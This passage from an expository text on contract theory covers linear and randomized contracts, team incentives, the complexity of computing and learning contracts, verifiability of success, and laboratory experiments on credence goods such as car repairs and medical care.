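| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

With a linear contract, the principal never keeps more than 1. But she could keep 2.8 by paying 97.2 for an output of 100 and nothing for any other output. If each output were a thousand times the previous one instead of ten times, with the costs adjusted to match, she could keep almost 3.

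In this example, the agent's costs use up nearly all of the value, and the principal can tell from the output exactly what he did. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen also proved that the ratio grows only with the logarithm of the spread in expected rewards, and the same holds for the spread in costs. A linear contract is therefore far from the best only if there are many actions and both spreads are very large, and they say that few if any popular versions of the model meet all three conditions. This is reassuring about extreme losses, but a bound of 2 or 3 still allows the principal to lose half or two thirds of her profit. The ratio can also be arbitrarily large with as few as three outcomes.

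More elaborate bonus schedules would not always help, because the best contract can earn the principal n − 1 times as much as any contract in which pay never falls as the outcome improves. But *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) shows that linear contracts are nearly optimal when the principal is sufficiently uncertain about what type of agent she faces.

### Lotteries, teams and ambiguity

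Carroll compared contracts that the principal chooses without randomness, but suspected that she could do better with a lottery. Kambhampati (2022) confirmed this in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showing that whenever the best contract in Carroll's model gives the agent a positive share, she can improve her guarantee by choosing at random among several shares. This works because the shortcut that hurts her most at one share may do no harm at another. In the running example, a free shortcut that succeeds 52% of the time tempts the agent at a share of 0.35 but not at 0.5, where he expects 26 from the shortcut and 30 from working. The lottery helps only if she evaluates her guarantee before the draw, because afterwards she has an ordinary linear contract.

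Carroll's result also changes when there are two agents. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, studies a principal whose agents have the same actions available but cannot affect each other's results. Suppose she hires two agents like the one in the running example, and both might have the same unknown shortcut. If she pays each of them 35.4 for his own success, her guarantee is 33.4 per agent, as before. If she instead pays each of them 44.2 only when both succeed, her guarantee rises to about 39.9 per agent. An agent whose colleague works still expects 0.8 × 44.2 = 35.4 for a success, so the shortcut must be just as productive as before for both to take it. But when both do take it, each agent's colleague is less likely to succeed, so the principal pays them less than she would for individual success.

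Kambhampati proves that, with two agents who can each succeed or fail, every best contract that treats them alike is nonlinear and makes each agent's pay rise with the other's success. When the principal knows all the actions, the informativeness principle rules out such pay, because a colleague's independent result is no evidence of an agent's own effort. Kambhampati's result holds even though, with many unknown actions, two agents paid this way can lead each other into easier and less productive work. He contrasts it with a 2022 result by Dai and Toikka, in which the principal fears that agents might also affect each other's work and the best contract is linear in what the team produces.

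The principal might also gain by keeping the agent uncertain, and Dütting and colleagues cover deliberately ambiguous contracts in their 2024 survey. Suppose an agent sells two products, and each customer is equally likely to want either one. He can prepare to sell one product at no cost, but preparing for both costs him 10. A sale is worth 100 to the principal. To make him prepare for both under an ordinary contract, the principal must pay him 20 for a sale of either product, and keeps 80.

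The principal could instead promise the agent 20 for sales of only one product and write down which one without telling him. If he always assumes the worst, he expects nothing from preparing for a single product, because it might be the wrong one. Preparing for both brings him an expected 10, which just covers his cost, so he does it, and the principal keeps 90. But he could also toss a coin to decide which product to prepare for. He would then have a one-in-four chance of earning 20 at no cost, whichever product she wrote down. To make him prepare for both, she would have to promise 40, which would bring her expected payment back to 20.

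## Computing and learning contracts for many actions and many workers

Grossman and Hart's procedure solves one linear program for each action the agent could take. This is quick for three actions, but many jobs consist of separate tasks that the agent can do in any combination. With n tasks he has 2ⁿ possible actions, so ten tasks give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. Each linear program must also compare its action with all the others. A principal choosing which of thirty workers to hire has the same difficulty, because she could form more than a billion teams.

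Computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to find a good contract without checking every combination. Feldman notes that they have worked almost exclusively on projects that either succeed or fail. In the examples that follow, success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, so a payment of 0.2 for success is a 20% share of the reward.

### One agent with many tasks

Paul Dütting, Tomer Ezra, Michal Feldman and Thomas Kesselheim introduced a model in 2021 in which a single agent can do any subset S of the tasks. The project succeeds with probability f(S), and the agent bears the total cost c(S). If the principal offers him a share α, he chooses the subset that maximizes αf(S) − c(S).

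Feldman gives an example with three tasks, which add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the probability of success and cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The agent starts doing the first task when his share reaches 0.1/0.3, or one third. He adds the second at 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and the third at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. These are the critical shares, at which his best set of tasks changes. Raising his share from one critical value to just below the next doesn't change what he does, so the principal would only be giving money away. She therefore only needs to compare the critical shares. She keeps 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2 at the first, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at the second and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 at the third, so she should offer one half.

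When the contributions add up like this, each task has one critical share, so n tasks have at most n critical shares. But tasks often overlap. In another of Feldman's examples, task 1 alone gives a 25% chance of success and task 2 alone gives 50%, but the two together give only 55%. Task 3 always adds 25 percentage points. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 cost 0.0125, 0.0375 and 0.125.

| Critical share | Tasks the agent does | Probability of success | Principal keeps |
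|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The agent does task 1, drops it for task 2, and later takes it up again, so three tasks now produce four critical shares. With many tasks, there could be very many such reversals. They remain manageable if the tasks are *gross substitutes*, a term from the theory of markets. Goods are gross substitutes if a buyer never drops one just because another has become more expensive. When the price of tea rises, he may buy more coffee, but he has no reason to give coffee up. A printer and its ink are not gross substitutes, because a buyer who gives up the printer when its price rises no longer needs the ink.

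The agent chooses tasks the way a buyer chooses items at given prices. Maximizing αf(S) − c(S) is the same as maximizing f(S) − c(S)/α, so he acts as if each task had a price equal to its cost divided by his share α. A larger share lowers all the prices by the same factor.

Under gross substitutes, the agent either adds a task or replaces one with a costlier task at each critical share (apart from ties, which a tiny change in the costs removes). If the tasks are ranked from 1 for the cheapest to n for the costliest, the ranks of the tasks he does add up to 1, 2, 3 and 6 in the table. This sum rises by at least 1 at every critical share and can never exceed 1 + 2 + … + n, which is n(n + 1)/2. Thirty tasks therefore have at most 465 critical shares, although they have more than a billion subsets.

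The principal can find these shares without listing the subsets. She first works out what the agent would do at shares of 0 and 1. In the example, he would do nothing at 0 and everything at 1. He would be indifferent between these two choices at a share of 0.175/0.8, or about 0.22, but he would do only task 2 there, so critical shares lie on both sides. She repeats the comparison on each side until she finds no new subset. To predict what he does at a given share, she can start with no tasks, repeatedly add the task whose value exceeds its price by the most, and stop when no remaining task is worth its price. This rule always finds his best subset under gross substitutes.

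### Where the method stops working

Tasks can overlap without being gross substitutes. Suppose the agent can advertise in a morning paper, in an evening paper, or on television, which reaches the readers of both. If the morning paper becomes more expensive, he may switch to television and drop the evening paper too, even though its price has not changed. These tasks satisfy only a weaker condition called submodularity, which means that each task adds less when the agent is already doing more of the others.

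Submodular projects can have as many as 2ⁿ − 1 critical shares, so listing them all is impractical when n is large. The team that introduced the model proved that finding the best contract is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always find it quickly unless P equals NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can also solve quickly, where "quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

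The proof uses cases in which only two shares could be best, and the hard part is predicting what the agent would do at each. This is a slightly awkward reason for a contract to be hard to find, because the agent has to solve the same problem himself. If no computer can solve it quickly, he probably can't either, yet the model assumes that he always picks his best subset.

The principal's problem stays hard even if she can find out, for any prices she names, which subset a perfectly rational agent would choose. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024) proved this in *The Query Complexity of Contracts*. Such a question is called a demand query. (A value query only gives the probability of success for one subset.) They constructed cases in which exponentially many contracts lead to different subsets but earn the principal the same amount, and hid a slightly better contract among them. Each query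 gives information about only a few subsets, so an algorithm that always finds the best contract needs exponentially many queries. The bound is on the number of queries rather than computing time, so it would hold even if P equaled NP.

With demand queries, an algorithm can find a contract within any chosen percentage of the best profit, and the number of queries grows only with n²/ε, where ε is the fraction of profit the principal is willing to lose. *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger, 2023) proves that with value queries alone, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit for submodular projects, unless P equals NP. *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (2025) objects that demand queries give the algorithm the solution to the agent's problem, however hard that problem is. The approximation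 result therefore shows only that setting the agent's share is easy once someone can predict what the agent will choose.

The best contract is easier to compute when tasks reinforce one another, meaning each task adds more when the agent does more of the others. The agent then never drops a task as his share rises, so there are at most n critical shares, and a fast algorithm can find his best subset of tasks at each.

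### Why a team cannot simply share its output

When several people work on one project, each may leave the effort to the others. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied partners who see only their total output and divide all of it among themselves. Suppose two partners split the output equally, and an extra hour of one partner's work costs him 6 and adds 10 to the output. The hour adds more than it costs, but he would receive only 5 of the 10, so he doesn't work it.

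Dividing the output differently would not solve the problem. Let partner i receive sᵢ(x) when output is x. The budget balances if these amounts always add up to x, a condition Border states explicitly in *Moral hazard in teams*. One more unit of output then gives partner i an extra sᵢ′(x), and these extra amounts add up to 1. Each partner will work efficiently only if he receives the full value of what his extra effort produces, which requires sᵢ′(x) = 1. This can't hold for every partner at once, because the total is only 1.

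The partners could solve the problem by giving up output, for example by handing all of it to an outsider whenever it fell below the efficient level. Each partner would then lose his whole share if he shirked. But the partners would find it hard to carry out this threat themselves, because after a shortfall they would all rather divide what there was. Holmström saw a new role for the principal, who can run a scheme in which the partners' shares don't add up to the total output. He thought this might give firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships.

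Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that the solution does not generally work when the partners are risk-averse. But risk-averse partners can sometimes reach the first best with a balanced budget under what he called a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them if output is low.

### What each worker must be paid

Now suppose the principal hires a team S for a project that succeeds with probability f(S). She sees whether the project succeeds, but not who worked. Worker i bears a cost cᵢ if he works, and she promises him tᵢ after success. If the others work, he will too as long as

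tᵢ f(S) − cᵢ ≥ tᵢ f(S without i).

The smallest payment that satisfies this is

tᵢ = cᵢ / [f(S) − f(S without i)].

The denominator is the worker's marginal contribution, the amount by which his work raises the probability of success. The formula is the same as for a single agent, except that the probability of success if he shirks now depends on his colleagues' work. A worker who contributes little is expensive to motivate because the project is almost as likely to succeed without him.

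Take two workers who each have a cost of 0.1. The project succeeds with probability 0.5 if one of them works, 0.8 if both do, and never if neither does.

| Team | Marginal contribution of each | Payment to each after success | Principal keeps | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both workers | 0.3 | 1/3 | 1/3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27 | 0.6 |

The second worker adds 0.3 to the expected reward and costs only 0.1, so hiring both would be efficient, but the principal hires only one. In a team of two, either worker could shirk and still collect a third of the reward half the time, so she has to leave each a rent of about 0.17. A worker on his own gets no rent, because the project would certainly fail if he shirked.

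Much of the loss comes from the principal seeing only the joint result. Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues (2026), in *Anonymous Contracts*, consider workers with separate jobs whose individual results the principal can see. If working costs a worker c, and he succeeds with probability q when he works and never when he shirks, she can pay him c/q for his own success. His expected pay then equals his cost, and she keeps the entire surplus. This may look unfair, though, because two workers who each succeed half the time but have costs of 0.1 and 0.01 would get 0.2 and 0.02 for a success.

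Economists more often let each worker choose how hard to work, which makes a worker's influence on his colleagues important. In *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026) find that the best contract generally equalizes the product of three quantities across everyone who receives incentive pay: how much a worker's extra effort adds to the team's performance, how much it encourages other productive members to work, and how strongly he responds to money. The principal should concentrate incentive pay on the most productive workers if workers can easily replace one another, and spread it more evenly if the project needs effort from all of them.

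### Choosing the team

Once the principal has chosen a team, the formula gives her the payments at once. The hard part is choosing the team. She wants the set S that maximizes

f(S) × (1 − Σ cᵢ/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is worker i's marginal contribution to that set. Even when f behaves well, this profit can rise and fall erratically as the team changes. Feldman (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Design*, pictures workers who each cover certain tasks. The reward depends on how many tasks the team covers, but a worker's pay depends on how many tasks only he covers. Every overlap therefore makes both of the workers involved more expensive.

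Babaioff and colleagues posed the problem in 2006 for projects made up of subtasks, each more likely to succeed if its worker makes an effort. According to Ezra and colleagues' summary of their results, a fast algorithm exists if the project needs every subtask to succeed, but the general problem is #P-hard, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. In 2012, Yuval Emek and Feldman studied projects that need only one successful subtask. They proved that finding the best contract is NP-hard, but also found a fast algorithm that approximates it as closely as the principal likes.

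When the workers' contributions add up, finding the most profitable team exactly is NP-hard, because it includes the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with the same total. But an algorithm can round the contributions slightly and find a team whose profit is within any chosen percentage of the best.

In a submodular project, where each worker adds less as the team grows, the principal keeps at least half of the reward if every member of the team S satisfies mᵢ ≥ √(2cᵢ f(S)). Squaring and rearranging this condition shows that each member's payment, cᵢ/mᵢ, is at most mᵢ/(2f(S)). Because the project is submodular, the marginal contributions add up to at most f(S), so the payments add up to at most one half. In the example, the single worker meets the condition, since 0.5 is more than √(2 × 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.32. The pair does not, since 0.3 is less than √(2 × 0.1 × 0.8)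 = 0.4, and the principal would keep only a third.

In 2023, the four researchers behind the single-agent model used this test in an algorithm for teams. It sets a price for each worker based on the square root of his cost, finds a valuable set at those prices, and removes workers until the rest pass. If the project is submodular, removing a worker never makes the others more expensive. The algorithm guarantees a fixed fraction of the best profit however many workers there are. At first, that fraction was 1/642.7 with value queries alone and 1/258 with demand queries. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) raised these guarantees to 1/6.128 and 1/3.287. *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) then reached 1/2.311, or about 43%, with value queries alone.

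There is limited room for improvement, because Ezra and colleagues had already shown that no fast algorithm with value queries can guarantee more than 70% of the best contract's profit, unless P equals NP. Later work by the original four researchers showed that even with both value and demand queries, an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to get arbitrarily close to the best contract.

Gross substitutes help less with teams than with a single agent. Feldman and colleagues consider a principal who matches each worker to at most one job. Losing one worker may set off a chain of reassignments, so his marginal contribution depends on everyone else. They proved that no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best team unless P equals NP. If the workers belong to separate trades, and only a fixed number from each trade can contribute, a fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close.

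| How the workers' efforts combine | What a fast algorithm can guarantee | Limit | What the limit rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up | As close to the best as desired | Exact best is NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Gross substitutes | About 43% of the best | Cannot get arbitrarily close | P ≠ NP |
| Submodular, value queries | About 43% | No more than 70% | P ≠ NP |
| Submodular, both kinds of query | About 43% | Cannot get arbitrarily close | Counting queries |
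| Best of several additive plans, value queries | 1/n of the best, up to a constant | No more than 4/n^(1/6) | Counting queries |
| Each worker adds more as the team grows | No fixed fraction | No fixed fraction | P ≠ NP |

These are all worst-case limits, and some matter only for very large teams. The bound of 4/n^(1/6), for example, rules out nothing unless a team has more than 4,096 workers.

If each worker can also choose among several tasks, paying one worker less can lead another to reduce his effort too, even in a submodular project. The same contract may also have several stable outcomes with very different profits. According to Feldman, an algorithm with both kinds of query can still guarantee a fixed fraction of the best profit in each of those outcomes. But if the principal also has a limited budget, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fraction.

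### Learning a contract by trial

So far the principal has known the costs and probabilities, or been able to ask about them. On an online labor platform she may know neither, but she can try contracts on a long series of workers. Chien-Ju Ho, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan began the study of this problem in 2014.

In each round, the principal posts a contract and a new agent arrives, whose costs and abilities may differ from those of earlier agents. She sees the outcome but not his costs, abilities or action. She receives her reward, pays him what the contract prescribes, and can then change the contract for the next round. Her *regret* is the difference between what the best single contract would have earned over all the rounds and what she earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, her average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

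A small change in a contract can greatly change the principal's profit. In the running example, where success is worth 100, the agent works only if the success payment is at least 20. The principal expects a profit of 64 at a payment of 20 and 63.2 at 21, but only 24.3 at 19. She loses most of her profit by paying slightly too little, but only a little by paying slightly too much. She can therefore test evenly spaced payments, because one of them will be just above the best payment and will earn almost as much.

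Rounding payments up is always safe for the principal under a linear contract, as Dütting and colleagues explain, but not under a general one. In their example with three outcomes, the best contract pays the agent 3 for an output of 7 and nothing otherwise, and the principal keeps 3.5. If she adds just 0.01 to the payment for an output of 1, the agent switches from hard work to moderate effort, and she keeps about 2.5.

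Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, found that the principal can still change the contract safely if she gives the agent the same small share of what she would keep from each outcome. In the example, giving up 1% means paying 0.01 for an output of 1 and 3.04 for an output of 7. The agent still works hard, and she keeps 3.465. Contracts close to this direction are also safe, but they form only a narrow cone. To be sure of testing a good contract, she must test enough contracts for these cones to cover every possible one, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

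Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, worked out how fast regret must grow, up to logarithmic factors. With m outcomes, only the m − 1 differences between payments affect what the agent does. If the principal wants a grid fine enough to lose only ε per round, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, she needs about (1/ε)^(m−1) points. Over T rounds she loses about Tε because the grid is not perfectly fine and about √(T/ε^(m−1)) while finding out which point is best. These are equal when ε is about T^(−1/(m+1)), which gives a regret of about T^(m/(m+1)). (Their grid does not consist of contracts alone. Each point combines a contract with the odds of each outcome that it leads to, which avoids the problem of sudden jumps.)

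Ignoring constants and logarithms, an average loss of 0.1 therefore takes about a thousand rounds with two outcomes, a million with five and a hundred billion with ten. A platform that replaces a pass-or-fail grade with a five-star rating may be able to write better contracts, but in the worst case it will take far longer to find one. For linear contracts, Zhu and colleagues proved that regret grows as T^(2/3) regardless of the number of outcomes, so a thousand rounds would be enough. This comparison slightly favors linear contracts, because their regret is relative to the best linear contract, which may earn much less than the best contract of any kind.

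No method can beat these rates in the worst case. Ai and colleagues prove this with an agent who has a great many actions, one of which costs slightly less than it appears to. The lower cost matters only in a small region of possible contracts, and the principal learns almost nothing about it from experiments elsewhere, so the principal has to search region by region. Zhu and colleagues had announced a similar bound, but Ai and colleagues found that the argument for it does not establish the stated rate for more than two outcomes.

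Real problems may be much easier than this. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) cites a method for general contracts whose regret grows as mⁿT^(4/5), where n is the number of actions, which is manageable if the agent has only a few actions. With two outcomes, *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) shows that learning a share is equivalent to the familiar problem of a shop trying out prices on a series of customers. If the agent's costs are regular enough, regret then grows only a little faster than √T.

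The principal also learns faster if she can examine a sample of agents and find out their costs and abilities. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (2026) proves that, regardless of the number of actions, a sample size proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε² is enough to find a share within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

### What the principal has to see

In these models, the principal sees almost nothing except the result. In *Transparency in Team Contracts*, she "only learns whether or not the project is eventually successful". Dasaratha and colleagues let her pay for an outcome such as revenue, but not for the quality of the work that produced it. Ai and colleagues point out that she must observe which outcome occurred to pay the agent, and their method learns only from that outcome. The algorithms that use queries also need outcomes, though less directly, because answering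 a value query requires knowing how often a given team succeeds. In practice, that would mean keeping a record of the team's past projects.

Errors in recording the outcome reduce the principal's profit more when she hires a team. Suppose one result in ten is recorded wrongly in the example with two workers. If she hires one of them, she must pay 0.25 for a recorded success instead of 0.2, and her profit falls from 0.4 to 0.375. If she hires both, each worker's contribution to the recorded success rate falls from 0.3 to 0.24, so she must pay each of them about 0.42, and her profit falls from 0.27 to 0.18.

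If a principal learns by trial and the record is her only evidence of success, she will learn to pay for any actions that produce false records of success. More rounds will not correct the mistake, because they add more of the same faulty evidence.

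## Verifiable success: what it means and why success pay fails without it

A court can use even a faulty record of success as evidence. Some tasks leave no record at all, so the outcome is hidden from the principal as well as the effort. The success payment of 20 in the running example deals only with hidden effort.

### Who can see the outcome

In *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, Watson (2021) sorts information by who has it. Information is private if one party observes it and the other does not. Many economists call information *observable* if both parties observe it. It is *verifiable* only if whoever enforces the contract, such as a court, can establish it too.

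Suppose a couple hires a singer for their wedding. Photographs and guests can show a court whether he turned up. The couple and the singer may both know that he sang badly, but the couple would struggle to prove it to a judge a year later. Other outcomes are known to only one party. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) mentions pain, which a patient feels but cannot prove in court.

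If a court cannot tell two outcomes apart, it has to enforce the same payment after both. In the running example, a contract based on the outcome would then become a flat wage, under which the agent shirks.

Verifiability can also be a matter of degree. *Incentive provision when contracting is costly* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2012) models a case in which both parties see the outcome, but a court can verify it only with probability v, which rises with the money they spend on specifying the contract. An agent who sues for an unpaid bonus b can expect to recover vb on average, so the principal can settle for that amount. To give the agent 20 after a success, the principal must therefore promise 20/v, which is 40 if v is one half and 200 if v is one tenth. If the success is worth only 100, a court might refuse to enforce a bonus of 200. If v is zero, no promise is large enough. In one dispute that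 reached the courts, in 2009, seventy-two bankers sued Dresdner Kleinwort and Commerzbank for €33 million in unpaid bonuses.

### How success escapes checking

Sometimes the outcome becomes known too late for pay to depend on it. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a mechanic who repairs a leaking car cooler by replacing only the gasket. The cooler works for a few days and then leaks again, by which time the owner has probably paid.

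In other cases checking is possible but expensive. A shopper who pays extra for organic vegetables could hire someone to watch the farm for a season, but this would cost far more than the vegetables. Cheaper checks may give wrong results. For example, a blood test may miss an infection that the treatment failed to cure. Such random errors make success pay more expensive, as the earlier calculations showed, but they don't make it useless.

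Faking is worse than random error because the agent can produce a false record whenever he wants one. For example, in one field study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, 11% of taxi drivers overcharged by manipulating the meter or inventing surcharges.

Only experts can judge some results. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) asks why governments grant patents, which create monopolies, when they could pay inventors a prize equal to the value of the invention. One reason is that people don't trust a judge to set the prize. The judge might not understand the invention, might have little reason to study it, or might conspire with the inventor to overstate its value.

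Sometimes only the agent ever finds out. In another study in the same review, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. If he had accepted a filling, his tooth would have been sound afterward, and he could not have learned that it had been sound before. A principal can hold back payment when the result is only delayed, but that would not have helped this patient.

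### The argument against success pay

Suppose nobody can verify the outcome in the running example, where success is worth 100 and work costs the agent 10. The argument that no contract will make him work has five premises:

1. A court can make payments depend only on verifiable facts and on what the parties say.
2. No verifiable fact is more likely if the agent works than if he shirks.
3. Whatever one party pays, the other receives.
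4. The parties deal with each other only once.
5. The agent does not care about success for its own sake.

Suppose only the principal sees the outcome. The contract could require her to report it and to pay 20 if she reports a success. But by the time she reports, the agent has finished and she already has whatever he produced. Reporting a success would cost her 20 and gain her nothing, so she always reports a failure. A more elaborate contract might allow many reports, each with its own payment, but she would always choose the one with the lowest payment. If that payment is s, the agent expects s − 10 from working and s from shirking, so he shirks whatever s is. Her best option is to set s at zero, which leaves her with 30 instead of the 64 she could expect if a court could verify success.

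If only the agent sees the outcome, he always claims a success. He then collects the 20 whatever happens, so he expects 10 from working and 20 from shirking. The principal would be left with 30 − 20 = 10, so she promises nothing and again expects 30.

The principal's freedom to lie therefore costs her 34, and she would gladly give it up. The agent also loses his rent of 6.

### When both parties see the outcome

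If both parties see the outcome, each can contradict the other's lies, but the contract still has to say what the agent is paid when their reports differ. Suppose the agent receives 20 if both report a success, nothing if both report a failure, and x if they disagree. After a success, the principal will tell the truth only if x is at least 20, because otherwise she could save money by denying it. After a failure, the agent will tell the truth only if x is no more than zero. No value of x satisfies both conditions. *Main Appendix Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) contains a similar argument that the principal will always give a bad report if it lowers the agent's pay whatever he reports himself.

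The contract can avoid this problem if the principal loses something by making a false report. In Tirole's example, a research unit tries to produce an innovation for a user. Neither can describe the innovation in advance, but both will recognize a useful one. Their contract lets the user accept what the unit offers and pay a fixed price, or refuse it and pay nothing. In the running example, the principal would accept a success at a price of 20, because she would gain 80, and she would refuse a failure. The agent would be paid only for a success, so he would work, and she would keep 64. The court would only need to establish whether she had accepted the result.

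This works as long as the parties cannot renegotiate. Tirole assumes that if they did, they would split the gain equally, which here means a price of 50. The agent could then offer something useless, wait for the principal to refuse it, and sell her the successful version for 50. He would still work, and she would expect 0.8 × 50 = 40, less than 64 but more than 30.

The principal must also be able to refuse the result. She cannot hand back a year of advice, for example. Kvaløy and Olsen assume that she receives the value as the agent produces it, which they think fits consulting, maintenance and IT services. In such cases her report is again only a claim, because she cannot back it by refusing the result.

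The parties may also disagree about how well the work went. MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, found that contracts with expert agents, such as physicians, are much harder to design if the agent gives his assessment first than if the principal does.

### Where the premises can fail

The premise about what a court can enforce is true almost by definition. But the parties can sometimes make more facts verifiable by appointing a competent arbitrator or by choosing a task whose success the agent can prove.

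It is much less plausible that no verifiable fact depends on effort. The log described earlier is complete 75% of the time if the agent works and 40% of the time if he shirks. If a court can read the log but cannot tell whether the task succeeded, the principal can pay 10/(0.75 − 0.40), or about 28.6, for a complete log. Her expected payment is 21.4 and she keeps 58.6, so she recovers most of what she lost even with this mediocre record, provided that the agent cannot complete the log without doing the work. She can also get evidence of effort by checking success only some of the time, or by comparing a worker's report with the reports of others.

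Watson defends the assumption that each party receives what the other pays. If the contract required the principal to pay an outsider, she and the agent would both gain by cancelling that payment and sharing the money. According to a 2003 result by the economist Bentley MacLeod, a contract without such payments cannot induce people to report private judgements truthfully. Bonuses based on the principal's own judgement therefore often require her to give up money that the agent does not receive.

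But Lang (2023), in *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations*, found an exception for agents who dislike risk more than the principal does. In the earlier example with a risk-averse agent, who values a payment s at √s, the principal could promise 36 after a good evaluation and a one-in-36 chance of 1,296 after a bad one. Both cost her 36 on average, so she has no reason to lie about the evaluation. The agent values the certain payment at 6 and the lottery at only 1, and that difference is large enough to make him work. The expected payment is 36, compared with 29 when a court can verify success. The principal must also be able to pay 1,296 for a project worth at most 100.

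The argument also changes if the parties expect to deal with each other again. A principal who falsely denies a success saves 20 today, but if the agent never trusts her again, she loses 34 in every later round. The prospect of that loss can deter her only if the agent can tell that she is lying.

Finally, some agents care about success itself. In the running example, work raises the chance of success by 0.5 and costs 10, so an agent who valued success at 20 or more would work without a bonus. Experiments with repairs and similar services give some idea of how common such agents are.

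### Repairs, medicine and other credence goods

A customer who takes her car to a garage often doesn't know what is wrong with it. She can tell afterwards whether it runs, but not whether it needed everything the mechanic did. Economists call such services *credence goods*, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer still worries after she has paid the bill.

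The seller can cheat the customer in three ways. He can replace only the gasket when the car needs a new cooler (undertreatment), install a new cooler when a gasket would do (overtreatment), or replace the gasket and charge for a new cooler (overcharging).

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, either of two rules can stop this. *Liability* requires the seller to solve the customer's problem. *Verifiability*, which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in contract theory, means that the customer can check which service she received, though not whether she needed it. Sellers should then choose prices that earn them the same profit on either service, leaving them no reason to provide the wrong one.

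Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested these rules on 936 students in 16 versions of a market, with and without liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and a chance for sellers to build a reputation. Groups of four sellers and four customers traded for 16 rounds. Each customer was equally likely to need a cheap service, which cost the seller 2, or an expensive one, which cost 6. The expensive service solved either problem. A solution was worth 10 to the customer, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6.

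The seller first posted a price for each service, and the customer decided whether to buy. He learned what she needed only after she decided, then chose a service and charged her. With neither rule in place, a selfish seller would always provide the cheap service at the higher price. That service would work half the time, so the customer would pay at most 3 (prices were whole numbers), and the seller would earn no more than 1. Theory therefore predicted no trade without the rules and full efficiency with either one.

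The results below come from the versions without competition or reputation.

| | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment, when the customer needed the expensive service | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Overcharging, when the customer needed the cheap service | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |

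Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability hardly helped. When customers could check which service they had received, about 95% of the posted prices still made the cheap service more profitable. Even at prices of 4 and 8, where a seller earned 2 from either service, 38% of customers who needed the cheap one got the expensive one. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to sellers' dislike of inequality, since the cheap service left the customer with 6, while the expensive one left her with 2, the same as the seller. In 2006, Dulleck and Kerschbamer had suggested that mechanics put the replaced parts in the customer's trunk. After the experiment, they and Sutter no longer thought this would be effective.

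Reputation and competition did not replace liability either. With neither rule in force, letting customers recognize sellers raised trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but it did not reduce undertreatment. Competition raised trade to 73%, but the market achieved only 13% of the possible gains. Verifiability helped somewhat more when combined with competition, and the market then achieved 34%. A theoretical model by Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2023) also suggests that verifiability can be a useful addition to liability when customers do not know the seller's costs.

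With neither liability nor verifiability, 27% of sellers still provided the right service in all 16 rounds, which contradicts the premise that agents care only about money. But customers could not identify these sellers in advance, and customers earned an average of 1.00 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by not trading.

Liability works only if someone can establish that the service failed, so it does not solve the problem of unverifiable success. In the laboratory, the rules prevented liable sellers from providing an insufficient service. A real patient would have to prove that a treatment had not worked, and the doctor could reply that she had ignored his advice. The experiment is better evidence of the value of verifiable success, which raised the share of possible gains achieved from 18% to 84%.

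*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei 2025) used the same costs and values in single-round markets with competing sellers. About 65% of human customers took part when there was neither rule or only verifiability, and 80% did under liability. In markets where language models played both roles, every customer bought under liability and none did without it. With neither rule, models instructed to maximize the seller's income always cheated, while those instructed to care about fairness or total gains were mostly honest. Customers could not see these instructions, so the honest sellers attracted no more business than the others.

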